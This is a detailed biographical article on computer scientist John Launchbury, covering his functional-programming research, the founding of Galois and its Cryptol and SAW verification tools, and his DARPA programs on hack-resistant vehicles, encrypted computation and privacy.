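# The career of John Launchbury, from Haskell research to DARPA

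## What did Launchbury contribute to functional programming and Haskell?

John Launchbury is a British and American computer scientist who works on programming languages and software security. He did research at the University of Glasgow and the Oregon Graduate Institute, founded the software company Galois in 1999, and later directed a technical office at DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US Department of Defense. He returned to Galois as chief scientist in 2017.

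Launchbury's early research was on functional languages, in which programmers build programs from functions that compute values instead of changing stored ones. In an imperative language such as C, a programmer can write x = x + 1, so the value of x can change as the program runs. In a purely functional language, a name keeps one value, and a function with the same input always returns the same output, as in mathematics. Programmers can therefore replace any expression with an equal one without changing what the program computes. This makes functional programs well suited to formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying what a system should do and proving that it does so. Functional languages are also convenient hosts for domain-specific languages, which are small programming languages for one kind of task, such as describing ciphers.

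Launchbury specialised in lazy functional languages. Under lazy evaluation, the computer works out an expression only when the program needs its value, and then at most once. A lazy program can therefore define an infinite list and use only the first ten items. The name comes from Henderson and Morris's 1976 paper *A Lazy Evaluator*. Their method delayed evaluating a function's parameters and the contents of lists, and never took more steps than the usual method. Hudak, Hughes and colleagues concede in *A History of Haskell* (2007) that even experienced programmers find it very hard to predict how much memory a lazy program will use. Haskell, the language Launchbury influenced most, is both lazy and purely functional. An international committee of researchers published its first definition in 1990.

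### The thesis on partial evaluation

Launchbury earned a first-class degree in mathematics at Oxford in 1985 and a master's degree in computation in 1986. He then moved to Glasgow, where John Hughes supervised his doctorate, and submitted his thesis in November 1989. The thesis is about partial evaluation, a technique that takes a program and some of its input, does all the work that depends only on that input in advance, and produces a new program that needs just the remaining input.

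Launchbury (1989), in *Projection Factorisations in Partial Evaluation*, illustrates the idea with a function that raises a number to a power:

```
power n b = if n == 0 then 1 else b * power (n-1) b
```

Suppose that n will always be 3. A partial evaluator can carry out every test of n and every recursive call straight away, because none of them depends on b. What remains is

```
power_3 b = b * (b * (b * 1))
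```

The new function has no tests, no calls and no parameter n. Launchbury reported a gain of around 300% for this example and a second one, which he called fairly low. He expected larger gains from interpreters, programs that read another program and carry out its instructions one at a time. Specialising an interpreter to one program produces, in effect, a compiled version of that program, and specialising the partial evaluator itself to the interpreter produces a compiler. Neil Jones's group in Copenhagen, which Launchbury visited twice, had already generated compilers this way for small example languages. The compiled code ran 5 to 20 times faster than the interpreted programs.

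Before specialising a program, a partial evaluator must distinguish values that will be available early ("static") from those available only when the program runs ("dynamic"). The Copenhagen group's analysis classified a whole value as dynamic if any part of it was, which wasted static information. For example, an interpreter typically keeps a table of variable names and their current values. The analysis would classify the whole table as dynamic because of the values, even though the names are in the program text from the start.

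Launchbury's remedy was to describe the static part of a value with a projection. A projection is a function that keeps some of a piece of data and blanks out the rest; it never adds information, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. For the power function, the projection takes the pair (n, b) to (n, blank). For the interpreter's table, it keeps every name and blanks every value. The analysis must then make sure that static data never depends on dynamic data. If a function receives x and passes g(x) on to another function, and the projections p and q mark the static parts of x and g(x), the condition is that

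q(g(x)) = q(g(p(x))).

This means that the static part of the result is the same whether or not the dynamic part of x is blanked out first. Launchbury showed that this condition is closely related to one in strictness analysis. Compilers for lazy languages use strictness analysis to find arguments that a function is certain to need, so that they can safely compute those arguments early.

Launchbury acknowledged the main gap in his method, which was that his analysis kept static and dynamic data properly apart but could not guarantee that specialisation would stop. If a static counter increases at each recursive call while a dynamic value determines when to finish, the partial evaluator produces a new version of the function for each value of the counter and never stops. The technique also covered only first-order programs, which do not pass functions to other functions as data. Davis (1994)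 started from this limit in *Projection-Based Program Analysis*. The thesis won the British Computer Society's distinguished dissertation prize, and Cambridge University Press published it as a book in 1991. Launchbury continued to work on projections for some years. In *Representing demand by partial projections*, Launchbury and Baraki (1996) reworked the strictness analysis to remove an awkward step in which the analyst first had to transform the program's functions.

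### What a lazy program does, step by step

As a lecturer at Glasgow, Launchbury turned to the question of cost. Theorists already had denotational semantics, which assigns to each program the mathematical value it computes and leaves out the steps. They also had abstract machines, which gave all the steps along with a good deal of implementation detail. In "A Natural Semantics for Lazy Evaluation" (1993) he found a level in between. His rules use one piece of machinery, a heap, which is simply a list of names, each with the expression it stands for. A typical statement has the form

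Γ : e ⇓ Δ : v

and means that expression e, starting with heap Γ, evaluates to v and leaves behind heap Δ.

Take the program `let x = 3*7 in x + x`. It goes through these stages:

| Heap | Expression |
|---|---|
| empty | let x = 3*7 in x + x |
| x ↦ 3*7 | x + x |
| x ↦ 21 | 21 + x |
| x ↦ 21 | 42 |

The rule for `let` puts x in the heap with its unevaluated expression; nobody has multiplied anything yet. The addition then needs its left-hand x. The rule for variables takes the entry out of the heap, evaluates 3*7, and puts x back with 21 in place of the multiplication. When the addition comes to its right-hand x, the answer is already there. (Taking the entry out has a useful side effect. In a circular definition such as `let x = x + 1 in x`, the evaluation goes looking for x, finds nothing, and gets stuck.)

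A cruder account of lazy evaluation would replace the name with its definition and get 3*7 + 3*7. The answer is the same, but the multiplication is done twice, and a semantics of that kind doesn't show how much work a program does. Writing down the heap makes it possible to count the multiplications and see what the program is storing. Researchers later used these rules to build a model for predicting how much heap a lazy program will allocate.

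Maraist, Odersky and Wadler, in *The Call-by-Need Lambda Calculus (Unabridged)*, pointed to models of sharing that predated Launchbury's, by Josephs and by Purushothaman and Seaman. Launchbury's model was simpler and also handled recursive definitions, and other researchers built on it. In *Deriving a Lazy Abstract Machine*, Peter Sestoft, who had commented on the draft of Launchbury's thesis, derived a lazy abstract machine from the model's rules and proved the harder steps correct.

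In the 1993 paper, Launchbury proved that his rules never contradict the denotational semantics. He only outlined a proof of the converse, called adequacy, which is that the rules reach an answer whenever the denotational semantics gives a program a proper value. Several attempts to fill in the outline failed. Joachim Breitner finally gave a rigorous proof by a more direct route, and checked it by machine, in *Adequacy of Launchbury's Natural Semantics for Lazy Evaluation*.

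### Getting rid of intermediate lists

Functional programmers often use lists to connect small functions. To add up the numbers from 1 to 1,000, they write `sum (from 1 1000)`, where one function makes the list and the other consumes it. This is clear but wasteful, because the computer allocates a thousand list cells, reads each one once and throws it away. Philip Wadler, also at Glasgow, had devised a general method for removing such structures, called deforestation. It had to keep track of earlier function calls to avoid running forever, and it worked only on programs in a very restricted form.

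*A Short Cut to Deforestation* (Gill, Launchbury and Peyton Jones, 1993) presented a more limited method that a real compiler could use. The method standardises how the functions in a pipeline produce and consume lists. Many functions that consume lists can be written using `foldr`. A list is a chain of cells, written with a colon, that ends in the empty list `[]`, and `foldr k z` replaces every colon with `k` and the final `[]` with `z`. For example, `sum` is `foldr (+) 0`, which turns `1 : (2 : (3 : []))` into `1 + (2 + (3 + 0))`.

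On the producing side, they rewrote each list-making function so that it takes the colon and the empty list as parameters:

```
from' lo hi cons nil =
  if lo > hi then nil
  else cons lo (from' (lo+1) hi cons nil)
```

A function named `build` supplies the real colon and the real `[]` when somebody does want a list, so `from lo hi` becomes `build (from' lo hi)`. One rule then does all the work:

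```
foldr k z (build g) = g k z
```

If the next step will replace every colon with k, the producer can use k from the start. In the example, the rule turns `sum (from 1 1000)` into `from' 1 1000 (+) 0`, which adds the numbers as it generates them, without making a list.

Without a restriction on g, the rule is false, because g could ignore its two parameters and return a fixed list, making the two sides differ. Launchbury and his co-authors therefore required g to work for every possible result type, which means it can only construct a result using the k and z it receives. They derived the rule's correctness from that fact alone. Haskell's type system could not express the restriction at the time, so they wrote the standard list functions in this style themselves, inside the Glasgow Haskell Compiler, and did not let programmers use `build`.

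They measured the effect on a program that places ten queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Its running time fell from 24.4 seconds to 8.8, and its memory allocation from 179 megabytes to 36. They chose the program because it is full of intermediate lists, so these gains are close to a best case, and they reported much more modest early results on more realistic programs. The rule also does not help with functions such as `tail`, which treat the first cell differently from the others, and it can remove only one of the two lists that go into `zip`, which pairs up their items. After finishing the paper, they found a 1977 report by W. H. Burge of IBM that already contained most of the essential ideas, including the key one of making colon and `[]` into parameters, but not quite the single rule. Gill later wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, and the Mathematics Genealogy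 Project's *Andrew Gill* entry lists Peyton Jones and Launchbury as his advisors.

### Changing state inside a pure function

Some algorithms, including those that use hash tables and many that work on graphs, are fast because they overwrite data as they run. Purely functional languages rule this out. Launchbury and Peyton Jones found a way to allow it without giving up purity, which they presented in *Lazy Functional State Threads* (1994) and explained at greater length in *State in Haskell* (1995).

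Their basic object is the state transformer, with the type `ST s a`. It is a function that takes a state and returns a new state along with a result of type a. Since the program passes the state along in a single thread and never keeps an old copy, the computer can overwrite the memory in place. A function called `runST` starts a thread with an empty state, runs it and hands back only the result. In modern notation a tiny example looks like this:

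```
three = runST (do v <- newVar 0
                  writeVar v 3
                  readVar v)
```

The thread creates a variable that holds 0, overwrites it with 3 and reads it. From outside, `three` is simply the number 3.

It is dangerous to let a variable escape the thread that created it. In `let v = runST (newVar True) in runST (readVar v)`, for example, the second thread reads a variable that belongs to the first. If other code could also write to that variable, the answer would depend on the order of evaluation, which the programmer does not control in a lazy language. Launchbury and Peyton Jones's *State in Haskell* shows that stamping each variable with its thread's identity and comparing stamps at run time does not solve the problem. Writing out a recursive definition one extra time, which should never change a program's meaning, can make the check report an error.

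Their solution is to have the compiler do the checking, by means of the type

```
runST :: (forall s. ST s a) -> a
```

The s labels the thread, and `forall s` requires the thread inside the brackets to be valid for any label. The thread in `three` passes because it uses only a variable that it created. But if v comes from another thread, `readVar v` is valid only for that thread's label, so the compiler rejects it. A variable also cannot escape by being returned from its own thread, because the result type would mention s, which has no meaning outside the brackets.

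This is the same principle that made the list rule safe a year earlier: code that has to work for every type cannot interfere with anything specific to one type. Supporting the new type took only a minor change to the type checker. It lets a programmer write a function that counts how often each item occurs in a list by updating an array in place, yet behaves like any other pure function to its callers. Hudak and colleagues call the discovery "exciting and entirely unexpected", and say that it offered, for the first time, a solid guarantee that side effects inside such a function could not affect code outside it. Peyton Jones co-wrote that history, so the praise is not wholly disinterested, but the guarantee has been proved.

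### Who did what in Haskell

The IO monad, Haskell's way of handling input and output, predates *State in Haskell*, although a widely repeated summary of Launchbury's career credits that paper with introducing it. A monad, in programming, is a general pattern for chaining computations so that each can use the result of the one before. Eugenio Moggi brought the idea from mathematics into the theory of programming languages in 1989, and Wadler saw that programmers could use it directly. According to Hudak and colleagues, Wadler and others at Glasgow soon realised that it suited input and output, and Peyton Jones and Wadler published the approach in January 1993 as "Imperative functional programming". Peyton Jones and Wadler also co-wrote that history, but Launchbury himself, writing with Peyton Jones, describes the 1994 work as a development of the 1993 paper and of an earlier one of his own.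 The 1994 work defined an input/output action as a state transformer whose state is the outside world, so that the same operations serve for input/output and for other state transformers.

The same summary says that Launchbury introduced do-notation, the layout in the `three` example, which lets programmers write chained computations as a list of steps. This is closer to the truth, but Hudak and colleagues credit the notation that Haskell adopted in 1996 to Mark Jones, who they say derived it from Launchbury's 1993 paper on lazy imperative programming.

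He also sat on the Haskell Committee, and *A History of Haskell* lists his affiliations as Glasgow and Oregon. He was probably not a member at the start, since his name is not among the fifteen on the May 1992 language report. He influenced the language mostly through research that was adopted in the compiler and later by the committee, including a 1991 paper with Peyton Jones on letting lazy programs handle raw machine numbers directly. At the 2005 Haskell Workshop he called for an "Industrial Haskell" to replace the 1998 standard, arguing that few real programs still kept to it, and a new committee formed to design a successor.

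### Oregon

Launchbury moved to the Oregon Graduate Institute in 1994. Sources differ on when he became a full professor there. Galois's biography of him says he was one before he founded the company in 1999, while another biography gives the date as 2000. The Haskell history, in a passage based on material from Launchbury, calls him "then a professor" in the late 1990s, which in American usage could mean any of several ranks. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in the field, made him a Fellow in 2010.

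His research in Oregon shifted from the inner workings of lazy languages to their uses, especially as hosts for domain-specific languages. A programmer can embed a small language in Haskell by writing its vocabulary as a library of Haskell functions, which lets the new language use Haskell's type checker and compiler. He applied this to hardware, working on ways to model the internal design of microprocessors and reason about it. Laziness suits this work because a program can represent a wire as an infinite list, with one value per clock tick, and compute only the values it needs. According to Hudak and colleagues, by the late 1990s he had begun to wonder what else functional languages, and Haskell in particular, could be used for, and he founded Galois to find clients for software built with them.

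## How did his research become the company Galois?

In the late 1990s, while still a professor in Oregon, Launchbury consulted for the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects US government communications. According to Galois, he and his colleagues at the Oregon Graduate Institute modelled a programmable cryptography chip that could run several encryption algorithms and was guaranteed to clear its registers, the small memory cells that hold data during a calculation. The agency had no technology for modelling whether its algorithms were correct, and the Oregon group showed that it could be done. The results circulated among government researchers, and a government contact asked Launchbury for something more general, a domain-specific language for describing ciphers.

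He hesitated because he and his colleagues had tried to build products at the university before, and he thought the need to publish conflicted with the need to make something good. He said that if you try to do both, "you end up with neither great research nor a ...".

McKinney (2011), testifying to Congress as Galois's chief executive, described an example from the institute, a multi-million-dollar project in the 1990s to improve the US Air Force's message-passing systems. The researchers delivered a mature prototype. In a controlled experiment against the existing system, it made engineers more productive and reduced their errors. The Air Force never deployed it, because the institute's job was research and there was no company to take it over. The story suited McKinney's argument for a federal programme that funds small companies, but it agrees with the reason Launchbury gives.

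Launchbury founded the company in 1999 as Galois Connections. It is named after Évariste Galois, a nineteenth-century French mathematician whose algebra underlies much of modern cryptography. The company's first contract was for the cipher language, which it named Cryptol.

Galois calls Launchbury its founder, but in 2009 gihyo.jp's *Functional Programming on the Cusp of Commercial Success* counted three co-founders. It named only Andy Adams-Moran, who had met the other two at Glasgow in the early 1990s. Iavor Diatchki, who began his doctorate in Oregon in 2000 and later joined the company, recalls in Haskell Interlude's *Iavor Diatchki* (2023) that Launchbury started it with "a few postdocs" from the institute. These accounts are compatible. Launchbury had the client and the contract, and at least two other researchers probably set up the firm with him.

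### How Cryptol works

Ciphers split blocks of bits into pieces, shuffle the pieces and recombine them, and programmers can easily get a length wrong. Cryptol is a purely functional language, much like a small Haskell, in which nearly everything is a sequence and a sequence's type includes its length. The type `[128]` means a sequence of 128 bits, and `[17]` is equally valid, whereas C programmers usually have to work in units of 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits.

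Hurd (2010), in *Formal Methods in Use at Galois, Inc*, took an example from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the US government's standard cipher. The published standard explains in prose that the cipher takes a block of 128 bits and a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and permits no other lengths. In the Cryptol of the time, this became

```
blockEncrypt :
  {k} (k >= 2, 4 >= k) => ([128], [64*k]) -> [128]
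```

Here k can only be 2, 3 or 4, so the key length, 64*k, must be 128, 192 or 256 bits. If a programmer supplies a 100-bit key, the type checker rejects the program before it runs. Because Cryptol's types can contain arithmetic, no algorithm can check every Cryptol program. Galois therefore wrote a checker that handled the kinds of arithmetic that ciphers typically need.

A Cryptol program is a specification that also runs. In 2005 Launchbury summed up its appeal as "One Specification, Many Uses". Cryptographers could use the same text to explore a design, produce test cases, check somebody else's implementation, or generate C, Java or a configuration for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer can change after manufacture.

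To check a hardware circuit, the tool first ran the Cryptol program symbolically, with unknowns in place of the input bits, and built a network of AND and NOT gates showing how each output bit depended on those unknowns. It did the same with the circuit. It then used a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to look for an input on which the two networks gave different outputs. If no such input exists, the circuit matches the Cryptol program on every input.

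Suppose, for example, that a specification calls for a 1 whenever two bits x and y differ, and that an engineer has built a circuit for

(x or y) and not (x and y).

There are only four combinations of x and y, and the specification and the circuit agree on all of them, so the solver finds no difference. A cipher with a 128-bit block and a 128-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, too many to test one at a time, but a solver can often rule out huge numbers of them together. Hurd reported that this method had exposed several bugs in Galois's own compiler from Cryptol to FPGAs.

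Users can also test their understanding of a specification before anyone has implemented it. *Developing Tools for Formal Specification and Verification* (Scott, 2026) gives the example of a function that flips every bit of an 8-bit number. Cryptol proves that flipping twice always gives back the original number. If the user tries to prove that flipping once does so, Cryptol returns 0 as a counterexample, since it becomes 255.

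### Did Cryptol help to choose AES?

Galois says Cryptol played a key part in the choice of AES. By its account, the competition was down to ten finalists as the company was forming, and Cryptol helped the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran it, pick the winner, Rijndael.

NIST's own record gives a different number and does not support so large a role. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) lists fifteen candidates in 1998 and five finalists in August 1999. NIST eliminated ten, which may explain the error. A team of NIST staff made the final choice. They had 37 papers submitted for a conference on the finalists, 136 further sets of public comments and the results of NIST's own speed tests. The hundred references and the acknowledgements in the report's original edition (Nechvatal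 and colleagues, 2000) mention neither Cryptol nor Galois.

They do include an NSA study of how the finalists would perform in hardware, so the agency could have used Cryptol in its own work without NIST having any reason to mention it. Launchbury also recalls a more modest role than the company does. He says Galois wrote the algorithms in Cryptol so that people could understand their structure and explore their behaviour. That is plausible, but there is no independent evidence that it affected the choice.

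### From circuits to software

Most cryptography runs as software, so Galois needed a way to compare ordinary programs with Cryptol specifications. It built the Software Analysis Workbench (SAW), which Scott dates to 2012. SAW works on the intermediate code that compilers produce before machine code, so one version can handle several programming languages.

Scott illustrates symbolic execution with a C function that takes an array of two numbers and an index, and returns the number at that index. SAW turns the function into a formula for its result, plus the condition that the index must be 0 or 1, since any other value would read memory outside the array. SAW can then compare such a formula with the Cryptol specification. It may prove them equivalent, produce an input on which they differ, or find a memory error. It may also run out of time without reaching an answer.

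Elliptic-curve algorithms, a newer class of ciphers and signatures that involve arithmetic on very large numbers, were too complicated to compare all at once, so Galois's engineers had to prove small parts equivalent and build up from there. Galois reports that they found an exploitable error this way, deep in the arithmetic of Bouncy Castle, a widely used open-source cryptography library. In its account, the company does not say when this happened or what an attacker could have done with the error, so its seriousness is hard to judge.

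Galois first let people outside government download Cryptol in 2008, but published the source code only in 2014, with version 2. By the time Diatchki started on Cryptol, many of its original developers had left. He told Haskell Interlude that he rewrote much of the front end, the part that reads and type-checks programs, and that this rewrite became version 2. Launchbury therefore contributed to Cryptol mainly by starting it and building a company that could keep it going, and later engineers did a great deal of the work on the present code.

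The best-known use of the tools began after he had left. From 2015, Galois worked with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to build Cryptol and SAW into the process its engineers use to update their cryptographic code. A proof covers only the version of the code that was checked, so the tools repeated the proofs after every update. Launchbury says that the whole process was automatic 98% of the time, and that federal agencies became interested because Amazon was using it. Kiniry (2024) reported that Cryptol and SAW courses were by then regularly offered to government, defence-industry and corporate teams.

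### A company that had to reinvent itself

Even with Cryptol, Galois still had to work out what kind of business it would be. In *A Business Case for Functional Programming*, Launchbury (2005) described the company's starting position as "Have FP, Can program", where FP is functional programming. The company took contracts from government and from local industry.

One early customer made machines for testing computer chips. It was bringing out a new model, and its own customers had old test programs in C that would not run on it. Galois wrote a translator. The hardest part was that the old programs stored lists of electrical connections as plain arrays and stepped through them directly, while the new machine required programs to go through a set of approved functions. An instruction such as

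```
b2 = *(c++);
```

had to become

```
b2 = conn_getbit(c, c_current++);
```

throughout, and the code still had to look familiar to the engineers who owned it. Galois built the translator on a tight schedule in Standard ML, another functional language, and it worked.

The company concluded that it had found a product. Many businesses had ageing programs in C and COBOL, so Galois built demonstrations, visited potential customers and looked for sales partners, but the market did not materialise. Launchbury thought the company had misjudged customers' budgets and their need for references from earlier clients, and had lost sight of its core business. He drew the lesson that "It's not about technology, it's about relationships", and called the aftermath "very challenging times".

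Galois then asked itself and its clients what it had done well. It decided to focus on high-assurance software, which comes with strong evidence, often proofs, that it behaves as specified. Cryptol was already an example. The timing was good because, from July 2002, a US national-security policy limited purchases of commercial security products to those that had passed an official evaluation. The most demanding evaluations required formal methods, which few companies could offer.

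A typical product was the Trusted Services Engine, a file server that let people on a secret network read files on less secret networks without leaking secrets back to them. Proving the entire server correct was impractical, so the engineers gave the critical task of controlling the disks to one small component. They wrote this component as a function in Isabelle, a program for constructing and checking proofs, and proved that activity at a higher level of secrecy could not affect anything at a lower one. They then generated about 800 lines of C from the same definition. The proof covered the Isabelle function, so it applied to the C only if the translation was correct.

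The strategy worked on a small scale. By the summer of 2005 Galois had 17 engineers and 8 support staff, and had made a profit in each of the previous three years. One product that didn't find a market was a secure wiki, originally designed to run on the file server. Galois licensed it to a Boston start-up, which McKinney told Congress was about to close a large funding round when the 2008 banking crisis hit.

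### The case for Haskell

Launchbury also tried to persuade other companies that functional languages made business sense. His favourite evidence was an experiment that Paul Hudak and Mark Jones had reported in 1994. The Naval Surface Warfare Center, a US Navy laboratory, had set experts in different languages the same task, a prototype of one component of the Aegis combat system. These are some of the results on his 2005 slides:

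| Language | Lines of code | Lines of documentation | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell | 85 | 465 | 10 |
| Haskell (another version) | 156 | 112 | 8 |
| Relational Lisp | 274 | 12 | 3 |
| Proteus | 293 | 79 | 26 |
| Awk | 250 | 150 | unreported |
| Ada | 767 | 714 | 23 |
| C++ | 1,105 | 130 | unreported |

The shorter Haskell program is a ninth of the length of the Ada program and a thirteenth of the length of the C++ one. The saving in time was much smaller. Haskell took 10 hours and Ada took 23, while the saving over C++ can't be calculated. Relational Lisp was the quickest entry in the table, at 3 hours. When Launchbury reused the figures in *Software Development in Haskell* (2008), he kept only one Haskell entry, Ada, C++ and Awk, so his audience didn't see that Relational Lisp had taken less time than Haskell.

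The experiment had only one or two programs per language, so it cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the programmer. The task was also a small prototype, which leaves out the years of maintenance that account for much of the cost of real software. Hudak and Jones, who reported the experiment, were hardly neutral, since Hudak helped design Haskell and Jones wrote a popular interpreter for it. The figures show that a skilled programmer could write a very short Haskell prototype in about a day, which is useful to a company that builds prototypes under contract. They cannot support a general claim about productivity, such as Launchbury's 2008 claim that Haskell code was two to ten times shorter and easier to maintain.

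In 2005, Launchbury's list of business problems with Haskell included debugging, libraries, support, government requirements and "abstraction addiction" among its programmers.

### The forecast for 2018

In the 2008 talk, Launchbury drew a timeline in which procedural languages gave way to object-oriented ones, which organise programs around bundles of data and operations. He predicted that these would in turn give way to an "Era of Functional Languages".

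His main reason was that chip makers were putting several processing cores on each chip. Mainstream languages are designed to run instructions one after another, so most programs could not use the extra cores. In a purely functional program, the order in which the computer evaluates independent expressions does not affect the answer, so the compiler can divide them among the cores. Launchbury also pointed to Microsoft's decision to support F#, a functional language, and to rising demand for trustworthy software and lower costs. He invited his listeners to meet him at the same conference in 2018 to judge his prediction.

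Launchbury's summary of the talk acknowledged that functional languages had long supplied ideas to mainstream languages without winning wide acceptance themselves, and predicted that this was about to change. By his deadline of 2018, it mostly had not. Most programmers still worked in languages such as Java, JavaScript, Python, C and C++. Functional ideas kept spreading to mainstream languages, with C++ gaining anonymous functions in 2011 and Java in 2014. After the deadline, Excel added LAMBDA, a feature that Gordon, whose doctoral research had contributed to input and output in Haskell, helped to develop.

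Galois relies on Haskell less exclusively than it once did. In 2005 it reported that all but two of its projects had used the language, while its later page "Haskell at Galois" says "many" have. Diatchki still prefers Haskell for most tools, but he said in 2023 that he would choose a language such as Rust or C++ if he expected speed to be a problem.

### Leaving Galois

Launchbury signed his 2008 slides as CEO of Galois, but in March 2011 McKinney testified to Congress as CEO and described him as "founder and chief scientist". The hearing record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Role of Small Business in Innovation and Job Creation*, also lists her as president and chief executive. He must have handed over the job between 2008 and March 2011. A widely repeated summary of his career, which makes him both chief executive and chief scientist from 2000 to 2014, is therefore wrong for at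 least the later years.

In 2014 the Portland Business Journal's *Defense department taps Portland security expert to help make computer systems safer* described Launchbury as "previously the CEO" and reported that he had left Galois. He was then a research professor at Willamette University in Oregon and was due to join DARPA's Information Innovation Office that summer.

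## What did he do at DARPA, and what were his three waves of AI?

Launchbury joined DARPA's Information Innovation Office (I2O) as a program manager in July 2014 and became its director in September 2015, according to DARPA. A program manager proposes a research program, persuades the agency's leaders to fund it, and oversees the companies and universities that do the work. An office director hires program managers, sets the office's strategy, and helps develop new programs and bring their results into use.

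DARPA deliberately keeps both jobs short. Most people hold them for four or five years, and the agency prints their leaving dates on their badges as a reminder (DARPA, 2016). In an interview for the same account, Launchbury said that "Nothing happens unless a program manager is passionate about it". He also thought that if none of the office's programs failed, the office was not being ambitious enough.

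Launchbury succeeded Dan Kaufman, who had directed I2O since its creation in August 2010, according to the Computer History Museum's *Dan Kaufman*. Kaufman left for Google in June 2015, according to Otto's *‘DARPA Dan’ joins Google’s mobile lab as deputy director*. Kaufman's deputy, Brian Pierce, ran the office over the summer. Launchbury was still director in February 2017 and returned to Galois later that year. Pierce then became director. ARLIS, the Maryland research centre he moved to, dates Pierce's time at I2O to 2014–2019.

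I2O was one of DARPA's six technical offices. *DARPA I2O Demystified* (Keromytis, 2017) listed 41 programs there in January 2017. Of these, 22 were about cybersecurity, 16 were about making sense of data, and only three were about partnership between people and machines. The office put its work on AI that understands context in this last group.

### Vehicles that resist hackers

Launchbury's first task was to oversee two existing programs, according to Galois' *John Launchbury to Join DARPA as Program Manager*. One was High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which aimed to build vehicle software that hackers could not take over. Its founding program manager was Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University.

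Launchbury already knew HACMS as a contractor. Galois was on the team working on aircraft, and in May 2014, two months before he joined DARPA, he co-authored a Galois talk on the subject. *Programming Languages for High-Assurance Autonomous Vehicles* (Pike, Hickey and colleagues, 2014) described Ivory, a domain-specific language embedded in Haskell that generates C code. Ivory leaves out features of C that often cause security holes, such as arithmetic on memory addresses. About three engineers had used it for a year and a half to build an autopilot. They wrote 15,000 lines of Ivory and generated another 10,000, which produced about 45,000 lines of C.

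*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA tested the results. Professional security testers received the complete design and source code of each vehicle and had six weeks to attack it remotely. They could not touch the vehicle, and the program assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

The testers began with an unmodified quadcopter. They connected to it in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The aircraft team then replaced much of its software and proved three things about the new version:

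- The software never reads or writes memory that it should not touch.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- If a valid command reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

The third property does not protect against jamming, which stops commands from arriving. When the testers tried again for six weeks, they could not break in. Each phase of HACMS lasted 18 months and the second ended in summer 2015, so this first success probably came before Launchbury reached DARPA.

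The second phase was more realistic, because manufacturers can rarely replace all the software in a vehicle. The team added an unverified camera application to the quadcopter and isolated it with seL4. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. Its developers had proved that its 10,000 lines of C behave as specified, which took 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof.

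This time the testers started with full administrator rights over the section of the computer that ran the camera. In one test they destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but the aircraft flew on normally. Boeing set up Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter big enough to carry two pilots, in a similar way. The testers could not get out of its camera section either, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled. Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* dates the attack on Little Bird to the summer of 2015, when Launchbury was a program manager.

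In the last phase, the researchers gave the helicopter a verified "geofence", a monitor that overrides other software to keep an aircraft inside a permitted area. Neither malware loaded by a disloyal mechanic nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave the area.

The tests were unusually demanding, since real attackers rarely start with the source code and control of part of the machine. Still, a team that fails for six weeks might succeed with more time, so much of the confidence must come from the proofs, which cover only what people thought to specify. An I2O official made this point in Federal Times' *What is the I2O and how does it fit in* (2015), saying that if the developers overlook a route from one piece of software to another, an attacker may be able to use it.

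Proofs can also rest on false assumptions. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output matches the source program. A tool that tested C compilers with random programs found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that nobody had verified and in the model of the hardware. The tool found none in the verified middle of the compiler, although every other compiler had bugs there.

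Fisher, Launchbury and Richards were assessing a program that two of them had managed, but DARPA later let outsiders attack the quadcopter at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the hackers could break into the camera software but could not get from there to the flight controls. According to Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the success of HACMS led Congress to direct the Defense Department, in a defence authorisation act, to study the program's methods.

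### Computing on encrypted data

The other program Launchbury took over was Programming Computation on Encrypted Data (PROCEED). Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or sent, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to do anything with it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data while it is still encrypted. A toy version encrypts numbers by multiplying them by a secret number, say 7. The data's owner turns 3 and 5 into 21 and 35 and sends them to another company's computer, which adds them and returns 56. The owner divides by 7 and gets the correct sum, 8, without the company ever seeing the 3 or the 5.

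Anyone could break that cipher, and it only works for simple arithmetic. In 2009 Craig Gentry of IBM found the first secure scheme that allowed any computation, but it was extremely slow. In AFCEA's *When Confidentiality and Security Collide*, Launchbury estimated it was roughly 100 trillion times slower than working on unencrypted data. PROCEED aimed to cut this to a billion times slower, which he compared to the gap between a supercomputer and a handheld device. By the time the program ended in 2015, the researchers had cut it to about 100 million times slower.

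That is a millionfold improvement. A calculation that takes one second on ordinary data would have taken about three million years with the original method, and about three years at the end of PROCEED. The technique was still too slow for most purposes, but Launchbury argued that it had become practical for small, specialised calculations in which secrecy is worth the wait. He arrived when the program was nearing its end, so most of the credit belongs to the researchers and the people who set up the program.

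### Brandeis

Launchbury seems to have conceived the privacy program Brandeis himself. DARPA (2015) announced it in March of that year, eight months after he arrived, with him as program manager. Program managers normally originate the programs they run. Brandeis is named after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who co-wrote an influential 1890 article on the right to privacy. DARPA planned for the program to last four and a half years, and IAPP's *DARPA's Brandeis project to cultivate privacy tech* gave its budget as "tens of millions of dollars".

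Organisations that share personal data usually remove the names or trust the recipient to keep the data safe. Removing names does not work well, because others can match what remains against public records. DARPA cited Latanya Sweeney's finding that date of birth, postal code and gender are enough to identify 87% of Americans. Trusting the recipient had also gone badly, as thieves had recently stolen as many as 80 million social security numbers from a health insurer. Launchbury wanted a third option, in which people could use data for an agreed purpose without seeing the rest of it.

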